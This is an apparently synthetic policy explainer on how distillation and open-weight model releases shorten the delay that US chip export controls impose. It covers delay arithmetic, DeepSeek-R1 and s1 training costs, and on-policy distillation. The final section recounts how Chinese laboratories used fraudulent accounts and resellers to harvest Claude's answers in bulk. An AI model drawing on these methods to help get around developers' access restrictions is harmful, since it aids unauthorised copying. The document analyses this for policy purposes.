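# How model distillation and open-weight releases shorten the delay that chip export controls impose

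## Chip controls, fixed capabilities and how delay is counted

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. This *compute denial* is meant to delay China's AI progress. Language models improve as developers use more computation to train them, so a country that cannot buy enough chips should reach each new ability later than one that can.

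Two practices shorten the delay. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, called its *weights*, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run the *open-weight* model. In *distillation*, developers train their own model, the *student*, on answers collected from a stronger model, the *teacher*. In both cases, another developer has already done much of the computation that chip controls make scarce.

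### What the controls restrict, and why

The present phase of the controls began in 2018, when US officials started urging the Netherlands to keep extreme ultraviolet lithography tools, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes, away from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC would otherwise have received its first tool in 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). The rules of October 2022 added AI chips, which at the time came mostly from US firms such as Nvidia. The rules define a restricted chip by two measures of performance, its total processing power and the speed of the links between chips (Gupta and Reddie, *The LLM Mirage*, 2026).

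The boundary has moved several times since. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that sorted countries into tiers and extended export controls to some model weights. Within four months the department announced that it would rescind the framework, and in December 2025 the Trump administration authorised exports of Nvidia's H200-class chips to approved customers in China under a revenue-sharing deal. Gupta and Reddie argue that the rules were unstable because the US government never specified which harm they were supposed to prevent, so the chip threshold became open to bargaining. Nobody can judge whether a delay is long enough without first naming the capability being delayed.

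*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard reasons for controlling chips rather than data or algorithms. Large training runs need physical sites and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can shut particular buyers out of the market for advanced chips. Arithmetic operations can be counted, so regulators can write a number into a rule.

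That number is *training compute*, the total of arithmetic operations that go into producing a model. The unit is the FLOP, one such operation. For language models a simple approximation works well:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The 6 arises because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This long first stage, called pre-training, produces the *base model*, a general model that shorter later stages turn into a chatbot or a coding agent. Researchers have found that models improve predictably with more parameters, data and compute, a pattern described by the scaling laws. If these laws hold,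 having fewer chips leads to a weaker model by reducing *C*.

The controls have had mixed results so far. They have clearly hurt Chinese chipmaking: US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, whereas China reportedly imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips legally in 2024. But a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained over 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and smugglers brought in more. In mid-2025, an AI Frontiers commentary concluded that the controls had "not really" held back Chinese models. It found more evidence of a chip shortage in deployment. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, it had to restrict access to its API, the paid interface outsiders use to query a model, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve everyone.

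A chip shortage offers little protection against dangerous uses of a model. Serving a chatbot to millions of people takes an enormous number of chips, but carrying out one network attack probably takes few. A shortage can therefore ruin a company's business plan and still leave a hostile user with enough hardware for an attack.

### A lead over a rival, and one skill out of its reach

Compute denial can serve two aims, and they behave very differently when a model gets out.

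One aim of chip controls is to keep American models ahead of Chinese ones by, say, a year, regardless of how capable *frontier models* (the most capable models at a given date) have become. The other is to deny a particular actor a *fixed capability*, which is one defined skill, such as completing a given network attack from start to finish. For this second aim, the delay is the time between the first appearance of that skill anywhere and the day the denied actor has it.

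A developer that publishes its best model, or whose rivals copy it, can regain its lead by training a better one. The better model does not, however, restore the delay before others reach a fixed capability. Once an actor holds weights that have that capability, later chip rules cannot take it away. One release therefore permanently ends the delay for everyone who can run the model.

Even without any release, preserving a lead does not stop others from reaching a fixed capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two conversions between money and performance. Hardware converts dollars into operations, and algorithms convert operations into performance. Both improve over time, so any given level of performance gets cheaper and more actors can afford it (the *access effect*). The same improvements also give each actor,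 including the biggest spender, more performance for the money it already spends (the *performance effect*). In the paper's illustration, a large investor reaches a dangerous "Capability X" first, followed by a moderately funded company and eventually an individual. By then the large investor has developed something much stronger, so it keeps its lead even though Capability X is widespread.

A chip control makes it harder for one country to convert money into computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview quoted by AI Frontiers, "Money has never been the problem for us," and added that the problem was the ban on chip shipments. DeepSeek can still get better at converting computing power into capability, at least through the improvements it learns about. Pilz and colleagues note that frontier developers publish much less about their methods than they used to,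 so some advances stay inside those companies for a while.

Delaying a capability is useful even if it eventually spreads to everyone, because defenders can use the time. A developer with the stronger model can search software for vulnerabilities, and its customers can repair them before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues argue that the success of such measures depends on the interval between discovery and proliferation, which is the delay as defined above. They are less hopeful about biology, where attack may stay easier than defence even for someone with a better model, so a month of delay may be worth less there than in software security.

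Some dangerous capabilities also never needed much compute. According to Pilz and colleagues, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 used in the same year. They mention it because similar tools could help design biological weapons. Gupta and Reddie point to small models that the Ukrainian military runs on modest hardware. Limits on the largest training runs do not delay capabilities of this kind, because the denied actor already has more than enough compute for them.

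### How fast the requirement falls

An actor that has to train everything itself needs less compute each year to reach a fixed capability. Estimates of how fast this requirement falls differ by more than a factor of ten, and much of the difference is because they measure different things.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019, a fall by a factor of about 1.7 a year. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a scaling law that relates a model's prediction error to its parameters and tokens, with each parameter and token counting for more over time. They fitted it to data from some 230 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about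 every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a little under a threefold fall each year. The figure covers only pre-training and excludes gains from fine-tuning and from prompting a model to reason step by step.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the research group Epoch AI, uses benchmark scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of ability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, it estimates the effect of compute from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which applies one recipe at several sizes. Multiplying compute by 2.72 adds 0.168 units of ability, while better methods add 0.297 units a year with compute held constant. The compute needed to reach a given ability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

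The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50. It depends heavily on which Llama generation is used. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives a factor of 20.

The highest figure comes from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who studied the question closest to the one an actor denied chips would ask. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures *catch-up*, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls after some model has first reached it. For each score level, the researcher fits a line to the successive record lows in compute. For 2023 to 2025, the median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines falls about 60-fold. After allowing for other evidence, the researcher's own estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

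Each of those lines is based on only a few models, so the estimates vary widely, from a yearly factor of 2 at one score level to nearly 30,000 at another. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were producing the result. When the researcher removed both, the median stayed at 16, the average dropped to 44, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections remained, namely that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Even so, for the year to September 2026 the researcher forecast a 20-fold fall and the critic about a 13-fold one, both well above 3, though the critic thought such a forecast would overstate real catch-up.

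For counting delay, the most important question about these estimates is whether they already include the effect of distillation. The threefold figure mostly excludes it, because it covers pre-training, and the critic in the MIRI discussion said analyses of that type leave out distillation and later training stages. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from the sixfold figure and got about fivefold when they included them. The exclusion is imperfect because laboratories seldom disclose what they trained on. Ho and colleagues think even OpenAI's o3, a frontier model at its release, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. The MIRI estimate includes distilled models on purpose, on the ground that developers will by default use existing models to train new ones. That is sensible for measuring catch-up, but anyone who treats 16 or 60 as the pace of *unaided* catch-up and then subtracts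 more time for distillation has counted distillation twice.

The same goes for the tenfold best guess (80% interval 2 to 50) in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which covers all stages of training. The essay attributes much of the measured progress to better data, including text that other models wrote. Its example is DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability using 3% of the teacher's training compute.

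*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the main algorithmic advances improve efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a 6-fold compute saving over its predecessor at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold saving at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If this pattern holds for larger runs, actors with too few chips for such runs benefit less than average from algorithmic progress, and chip controls work somewhat better than a single yearly rate of progress implies. The experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so extending the pattern to runs ten million times larger is a guess.

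### The delay without copying

These quantities fit into a simple model. Let *C* be the compute that the capability needed when it first appeared, and *B* the largest run that the denied actor can manage on that date. Each year the requirement falls by a factor *e* and the actor's largest run grows by a factor *b*. (The letter *e* is an ordinary number here and has nothing to do with the base of natural logarithms.) After *t* years the requirement is *C*/*e*ᵗ and the actor's largest run is *B* × *b*ᵗ. The actor reaches the capability when the two are equal, and solving for *t* gives

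$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln(e \times b)}$$

If a capability first appears in a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a denied actor can manage 10²⁵, the level that GPT-4 was the first model to pass, the gap is 50-fold. With *e* = 3 and *b* = 2, the gap closes by a factor of 6 each year, so the delay is ln 50 / ln 6 = 2.18 years, or about 26 months. With *e* = 6 and the same *b*, it is about 19 months. The table gives the delay for the same case under the other estimates, and the extra delay a government would get by halving *B*.

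| Yearly fall in requirement (*e*) | Estimate | Distilled models included? | Delay | Gain from halving *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | mostly not | 26 months | 4.6 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | no, as far as known | 19 months | 3.3 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | yes | 16 months | 2.8 months |
| 16 | MIRI, median | yes | 14 months | 2.4 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | yes | 10 months | 1.7 months |

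The last column is discouraging for compute denial, because the faster methods improve, the less delay each withheld chip causes. Halving a rival's largest training run would be a major enforcement achievement, but it would delay the rival by less than five months even on the slowest estimate of progress.

Controls can also lower *b*, the growth rate. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, a factor of 4 a year. If controls hold a rival to a factor of 2 a year when it would otherwise have kept that pace, the delay in the example (with *e* = 3) rises from 19 months to 26. Smuggling shortens the delay, since every diverted chip raises *B*.

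This crude model treats a capability as appearing at a definite level of compute, although in practice data and later training stages also matter. It also assumes that the denied actor learns of each new method as soon as anyone else does. Where laboratories keep their methods secret, *e* is lower for outsiders than for the field as a whole, so the true delay is longer.

### Waiting for weights, and distilling

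So far the denied actor has worked alone. It has two other routes, and it needs only one of the three to succeed:

$$\text{actual delay} = \min(\text{independent training},\ \text{waiting for weights},\ \text{distilling})$$

If a laboratory publishes weights with the capability four months after it first appears, the delay drops from 26 months to 4. It also drops to 4 if the starting point was 19 or 10 months, so after an early release the dispute about algorithmic progress no longer matters for that capability. The release removes the most delay for the weakest actors. Under the same assumptions (*e* = 3, *b* = 2), a group whose largest run is 10²² FLOP would need about six years to reach the capability alone. After the release, it also waits four months, provided it can get enough hardware to run the model.

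Distilling takes longer than downloading and requires more from the actor. Distillation time runs from when the actor can query a teacher that has the skill to when the student has it. The actor must collect enough of the teacher's answers and have a base model good enough to learn from them. Chip controls still have some effect because training a base model takes compute, but an actor can often start from an open-weight one. Restrictions on who may query the teacher affect this route more directly. Pilz and colleagues also mention theft of weights by rival companies or states, which would add a fourth term to the minimum.

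Because the shortest route sets the delay, lengthening any other route does not change it. If open weights arrive in four months, adding a year to independent training has no effect. Banning the release of those weights would add at most a month if distillation takes five.

However, the routes partly depend on each other, which helps the controls. The laboratory that publishes the weights has to train the model first, and it may be short of chips itself. If a Chinese laboratory's largest run is 10²⁶ FLOP, then with *e* = 3 and *b* = 2 it needs about 11 months to match the capability by its own training, and nobody can download its weights before then. With half the compute, the laboratory and everyone counting on its release would wait 15 months. This minimum delay no longer holds if the laboratory can distil the capability from a foreign model. It also doesn't apply to a release by an American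 laboratory, which can buy all the chips it can pay for.

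## DeepSeek-R1: what it costs to copy reasoning into a smaller model

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It also published six much smaller models that it had trained on R1's reasoning. DeepSeek built these from open-weight models in Alibaba's Qwen series and Meta's Llama series, and the best of the six came close to R1 at contest mathematics. DeepSeek described the procedure in enough detail to show which costs fall on the developer of a distilled model and which others have already paid.

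### How DeepSeek made the training data

The text that such a model writes before its final answer is a *reasoning trace*. DeepSeek did not get its first traces from people. It trained a predecessor, R1-Zero, by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. According to DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a simple program rewarded correct final answers. The weight of attempt *i* in the update was

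$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Over 10,400 training steps R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and it went back to check its own work more often.

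R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore started again from the same base model with a few thousand cleaned-up examples, followed by more reinforcement learning. It used the resulting intermediate model to produce training data:

1. DeepSeek collected a large set of problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, with answers it could check.
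2. The intermediate model answered each problem several times.
3. DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. Where a simple rule could not decide, its older model V3 compared the answer with a reference solution.
4. It discarded traces that mixed languages or were otherwise messy.
5. To the roughly 600,000 examples that remained, it added about 200,000 on writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, partly from V3's own training data.

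The result was 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. DeepSeek used this set in a later stage of R1's training and to train the six students. It trained each student on the examples two or three times to predict the next token of the teacher's text, just as a base model is trained to predict the next token of a web page. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the students, although it thought doing so could improve them substantially.

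### Traces against trial and error

The table compares R1, four of the students and a control. GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 70 billion parameters | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
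| Student, 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

As a control, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. The control scored 47.0 on AIME, against 72.6 for the distilled student, which started from the same base model. At 512 attempts per step, the control generated over five million solutions during training, many of them thousands of tokens long, while the student needed only 800,000 existing examples.

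A weaker model rarely finds a long correct solution by itself, so reinforcement learning has few successes to reinforce. In early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, DeepSeek saw no meaningful gain on AIME, because the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. The teacher's traces supply the correct solutions that such models rarely produce. However, the comparison between reinforcement learning and distillation rests on one control run by one laboratory, and a better-tuned run might have closed some of the gap.

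The comparison also leaves out the cost of producing the teacher, R1, which anyone who trains on R1's traces avoids. DeepSeek used 101,000 H800 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating the data. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first US export rules. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $294,000, not counting the pre-training of the base model.

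### A thousand examples, seven GPU-hours

Most of the 800,000 examples may have been unnecessary. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions and obtained a reasoning trace for each through the API of Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. They removed badly formatted questions, then any that either of two Qwen models could answer, and picked 1,000 of the rest from 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven GPU-hours.

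The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before this training and 15 afterwards. A change in how the model was run raised this to 17. Whenever it was about to end its reasoning, the software suppressed the stop signal and appended the word "Wait", which often led the model to find its own mistake. Gemini, the teacher model, solved 18.

With only 30 problems, a difference of two may be luck. The jump from 8 to 15 is harder to attribute to luck, and scores on 500 other competition problems also rose, from 84.0% to 92.6%. The choice of examples mattered too. Training on 1,000 random examples gave much worse results than training on the chosen 1,000, and using all 59,000 brought no substantial gain. Nearly half of the chosen traces ended in a wrong answer. Muennighoff and colleagues kept them because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning, which a wrong solution can still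 show.

A thousand examples cannot teach a model much mathematics, so Qwen2.5-32B must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. Training on the traces got it to use that knowledge in long attempts that included checking its own work. DeepSeek's paper similarly concludes, about reinforcement learning, that pre-trained models already have considerable potential for complex reasoning.

Suppose we measure the delay by how long it took to match o1-preview's AIME score of 44.6%. OpenAI's o1 models, the first reasoning models, appeared in September 2024. By January 2025, anyone with 16 suitable chips and a thousand Gemini traces could match that score, so the delay was about four months. That figure applies to contest mathematics but not to everything o1-preview could do. On GPQA Diamond, the s1 model scored 59.6%, compared with 73.3% for o1-preview.

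Distillation shortened the wait for developers who could not have run DeepSeek's training themselves. DeepSeek did at least as well in the same month with its own reinforcement learning, so a laboratory that strong did not need a teacher model for this skill.

### The base model carries most of the cost

Alibaba pre-trained the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). For the 32-billion-parameter model, the formula *C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D* gives about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same formula, two or three passes through DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens took 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 1,400 to 2,100 times less. The s1 run used 16 H100s for 26 minutes. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in this kind of training, so the run used no more than 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the base model's pre-training compute.

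The 32-billion-parameter student needs less memory than R1, but its base model took about as much compute to train as R1's. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the teacher's base, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen2.5-32B, the student's base, took slightly more.

So distillation takes the least compute where strong open weights already exist. The group from the previous section that can manage a training run of 10²² FLOP has enough compute for DeepSeek's whole distillation run several times over, but pre-training Qwen2.5-32B takes 350 times what it has. If the requirement falls threefold each year and the group's compute budget doubles, it needs more than three years before it can train such a base itself, a wait it avoids by downloading the Qwen weights. For an actor that can manage 10²⁵ FLOP,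 the open base saves only money and some weeks of work.

The quality of the base model also limits the student. All six students learned from the same examples, and their AIME scores ranged from 28.9 to 72.6. Size explains much of that range but not all, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama student. If a more dangerous skill needs a stronger base model than any laboratory has released, an actor denied chips would have to pre-train its own.

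Base models may also contain some distilled material. DeepSeek reports that the web pages in V3-Base's training data included a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add them on purpose. It repeated its reinforcement-learning experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1 existed, so the training data could not have included o1-style traces. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's ordinary instruction-tuned version. Models can evidently learn to reason at length without training on another model's traces, at least to a modest level.

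### Why the imitations of 2023 fell short

Copying a leading model had looked cheap before, in March 2023, when a team at Stanford University trained Alpaca, a small student model based on Meta's LLaMA, on answers from an OpenAI model. Its fluent replies suggested that anyone could imitate a commercial chatbot. Two months later, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reported that such students picked up the teacher's style and its way of following instructions but improved little in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Crowd workers who rated the answers had trouble seeing these shortcomings. The paper concluded that companies could protect their advantage by pre-training better base models, since a rival with an equally good base could easily mimic the rest.

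Reasoning traces weakened the first half of that finding. If the training data gives only the answer to a hard problem, the student model can imitate only that answer. DeepSeek's mathematics examples average about 6,000 tokens and show how to reach the answer, including mistakes and the checks that catch them. The student can then apply the procedure to new problems.

Base models had also improved greatly between LLaMA and Qwen2.5, which may explain some or all of the improvement in the student models. The s1 experiment is better evidence of what the traces contribute because it holds the base model fixed. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through Alibaba's ordinary post-training, and fine-tuning it on a thousand reasoning traces still nearly doubled its AIME score.

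*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a student model that learned to operate websites from 2,322 recorded sessions of Gemini 3 Pro. The student completed 41.5% of the tasks on WebArena, a test of this skill, when the recordings included Gemini's reasoning, and 33.6% when they did not.

The 2023 result on factual accuracy may well still hold. DeepSeek tested its students on mathematics, science and programming but did not report results on factual questions. R1's own scores give some indication of what to expect. R1 shares a base model with V3, and its reasoning training raised the AIME score from V3's 39.2 to 79.8, but raised the score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, only from 24.9 to 30.1. A skill that depends on little-known facts should therefore be harder to copy through traces than one that depends on working through steps,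 unless the student's base model already has the facts.

### What a developer gains from holding the teacher's weights

An API usually returns text. For each position in an answer, the customer sees the one token that the teacher happened to choose. Someone who has the teacher's weights can also see the probability it gave to every other token, and can train the student to match the whole distribution by minimising

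$$L = -\sum_{a} p_T(a)\,\log p_S(a)$$

at each position, where *p*_T(*a*) and *p*_S(*a*) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token *a*. If the teacher puts 70% on one continuation and 25% on another, the student learns from a single example that both are reasonable. From text alone it would need many samples to find that out.

The weights also allow *on-policy distillation*, in which the student learns from its own attempts. A student trained only on the teacher's text sees only situations that the teacher got into. When it later makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it is in unfamiliar territory, and further errors tend to follow. In on-policy distillation the student writes the attempt, and the teacher works out at every position which next token it would have preferred (*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives a formal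 definition). A simple version, which *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) uses as a baseline, gives the student's *n*th token, *y*ₙ, the score

$$A_n = \log p_T(y_n) - \log p_S(y_n)$$

with both probabilities conditional on everything the student has written so far. If the student gave its token a probability of 40% and the teacher would have given it 2%, the score is −3.0, and training makes that token less likely.

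On-policy distillation scores every token in a solution, thousands for a long attempt, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning scores the whole solution once. It also doesn't require a known right answer. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies it at a stage before fine-tuning, on general text where no program could check the result. This matters for skills that are hard to grade automatically, because DeepSeek's filtering and reinforcement learning both need a reliable check to work well.

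Alibaba used both techniques for the smaller models in its Qwen3 series. The smaller models learned from the token probabilities of larger ones, first on text the larger models had written and then on the smaller models' own attempts. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that this gave better results than training the smaller models with the four-stage process used for the flagships, which includes reinforcement learning, and took a tenth of the GPU-hours. The saving applies only to post-training and requires an existing flagship model to act as the teacher.

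Academic groups now run distillation on very little hardware. Each run in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used two Nvidia B200 chips. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) used 8 H100s for a student model of 1.7 billion parameters and 32 for students of up to 8 billion. Export controls are unlikely to prevent runs of this size, because smuggling or renting a few dozen chips is far easier than assembling the thousands that pre-training takes.

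These experiments usually use a teacher and student from the same model family. Comparing their probabilities token by token is simplest when both split text into the same tokens, and closely related models generally do. An open family that ranges from very small to very large models therefore provides both the teacher and a matching base for the student. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026), for instance, distils an open 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into an open 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base.

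It is less clear how much an API customer loses by comparison. The method in *OPRD* (2026) trains the student on the teacher's internal states, which no API returns. But other work suggests that much of the benefit does not require continuous access to the teacher. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) argues that it is often better to collect the student's attempts once, before training, and learn from the teacher's judgement of those. This requires using the teacher only once. When the student kept writing new attempts during training, they grew longer and contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm", eventually exceeding the teacher's own level.

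Text can also partly replace the teacher's probabilities. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a student that works through tasks in three rounds while DeepSeek V4 Pro runs alongside as a "shadow teacher". The student then trains on the teacher's written responses, with extra emphasis on the cases where the two disagreed, so the loss function doesn't require the teacher's weights.

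### When distilling beats training from scratch

The most careful measurements of the trade-off come from Apple. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Their students learned from the teacher's token probabilities during pre-training, so the study concerns distilling the base model itself rather than adding reasoning to a finished one. In the rough approximation that the earlier formula uses, the total cost is

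$$C \approx 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T$$

The first term is the compute used to train a student with *N*_S parameters on *D*_S tokens. The second is the compute used to run the teacher to get its probabilities for those tokens, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher on *D*_T tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter student trained on 1 trillion tokens, with a 70-billion-parameter teacher trained on 15 trillion, the terms are 4.8 × 10²², 1.4 × 10²³ and 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the teacher's training accounts for nearly all of the total.

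Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer must spend compute on all three terms to get one student, it should train the student directly on data instead. Distillation gives a better student for the same compute only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. Even then, ordinary training catches up once compute passes a threshold that grows with the size of the student.

A country under chip controls is well placed to meet both conditions, so distillation helps most in the situation that the controls are meant to create. Someone else has already trained the teacher, which removes the largest compute requirement. If the teacher is available through an API, it runs on the provider's chips, and the customer pays for that compute with money, which export controls do not limit. An actor with few chips is also more likely to be below the point where ordinary training catches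 up with distillation.

The same study found an obstacle called the *capacity gap*. As the teacher improves, its predictions become harder for a given student to match, and past some point a better teacher produces a worse student. A small student therefore learns best from a moderately good teacher, and benefiting from a frontier teacher takes a larger or better-trained student, which requires more compute.

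Similarly, *CoT-Proxy* (2026) cites evidence that small models learn poorly from the traces of strong reasoners. In the experiment with web agents, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded more often with a smaller thinking budget, and one suggested benefit is that concise traces are easier for the student to learn from. Developers can work around part of the gap by choosing simpler traces. Apple's experiments stop at 12.6 billion parameters and measure prediction error rather than success at tasks, so they do not show where the limit lies when a large open-weight model learns from a frontier teacher.

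### Copying long tasks

The examples in DeepSeek's data averaged one exchange each, and DeepSeek warned that this might limit R1 in longer conversations. One exchange is enough for a mathematics problem, but breaking into a computer network can take hundreds of steps, each of which depends on how the system responded to the last. The data hardly covered work of this kind. R1 itself could not use tools such as search engines, and it was only moderately better than V3 at repairing real software (49.2% against 42.0% on SWE-bench Verified).

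*CoT-Proxy* reports that student models that reasoned well on single questions were still weak at long tasks in late 2026. Several groups have since distilled long-task skills separately, with surprisingly little data. The web-agent student learned from 2,322 sessions, and the student that trained alongside DeepSeek V4 Pro began with 859 examples from 91 tasks. Neither fully copied its teacher's abilities. The web agent failed more than half of its test tasks, and the other system still relied on the teacher to judge possible next steps while it worked.

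Whether such a student can handle tasks unlike those in its training depends on what it copies. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) compared students that learned only which action to take with students that also learned a *world model*, which predicts what an action would do. The world model raised accuracy from 89.5% to 98.9% on short plans and by 45.8 percentage points on the longest plans, which had 9 to 20 operations. Students without it learned faster at first and then levelled off. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gives a related reason to distil full reasoning. If a model learning to choose between two ways of continuing an engineering task trains on the correct choices alone, it memorises them and does not learn how to judge.

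*CoT-Proxy* suggests that hiding the reasoning traces protects a developer's model less than these results seem to imply. It trained students that could already reason, with 4 and 32 billion parameters, on the teacher's actions alone. Every example left the space for reasoning empty, and a penalty kept the students close to their original behaviour. On AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks across simulated apps, and on SWE-bench Verified, the students adopted the teacher's way of handling long tasks and carried it out with their own reasoning.

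Differences between the student models may explain the apparent conflict with the web-agent result. A student that already reasons can infer why the teacher acted as it did, and such models have been free to download since R1's release. A coding agent's customers need to see the commands it runs on their machines, so they can record those commands and train a model on them even if the developer hides all the reasoning traces.

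## The distillation campaigns against Claude, 2025 to 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million *exchanges*, each consisting of a request and Claude's reply. By its count, MiniMax generated over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. In September Anthropic published further counts, for five laboratories, that add up to about 190 million.

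How much delay such copying removes depends on what a laboratory does with the answers and how many chips it needs to do it.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid what the laboratories did, so this was *unauthorised distillation*, which US developers call a distillation attack. The laboratories got around the restrictions through resellers and false accounts, and replaced the accounts that Anthropic closed.

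The campaigns mostly targeted Claude's skill at tool use and multi-step programming, which DeepSeek's R1 data, with its single exchanges, had hardly covered. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Distillation may therefore be possible within a day of a model going on general sale.

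Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, described later campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages below are these counts divided by the length of each period.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
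| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

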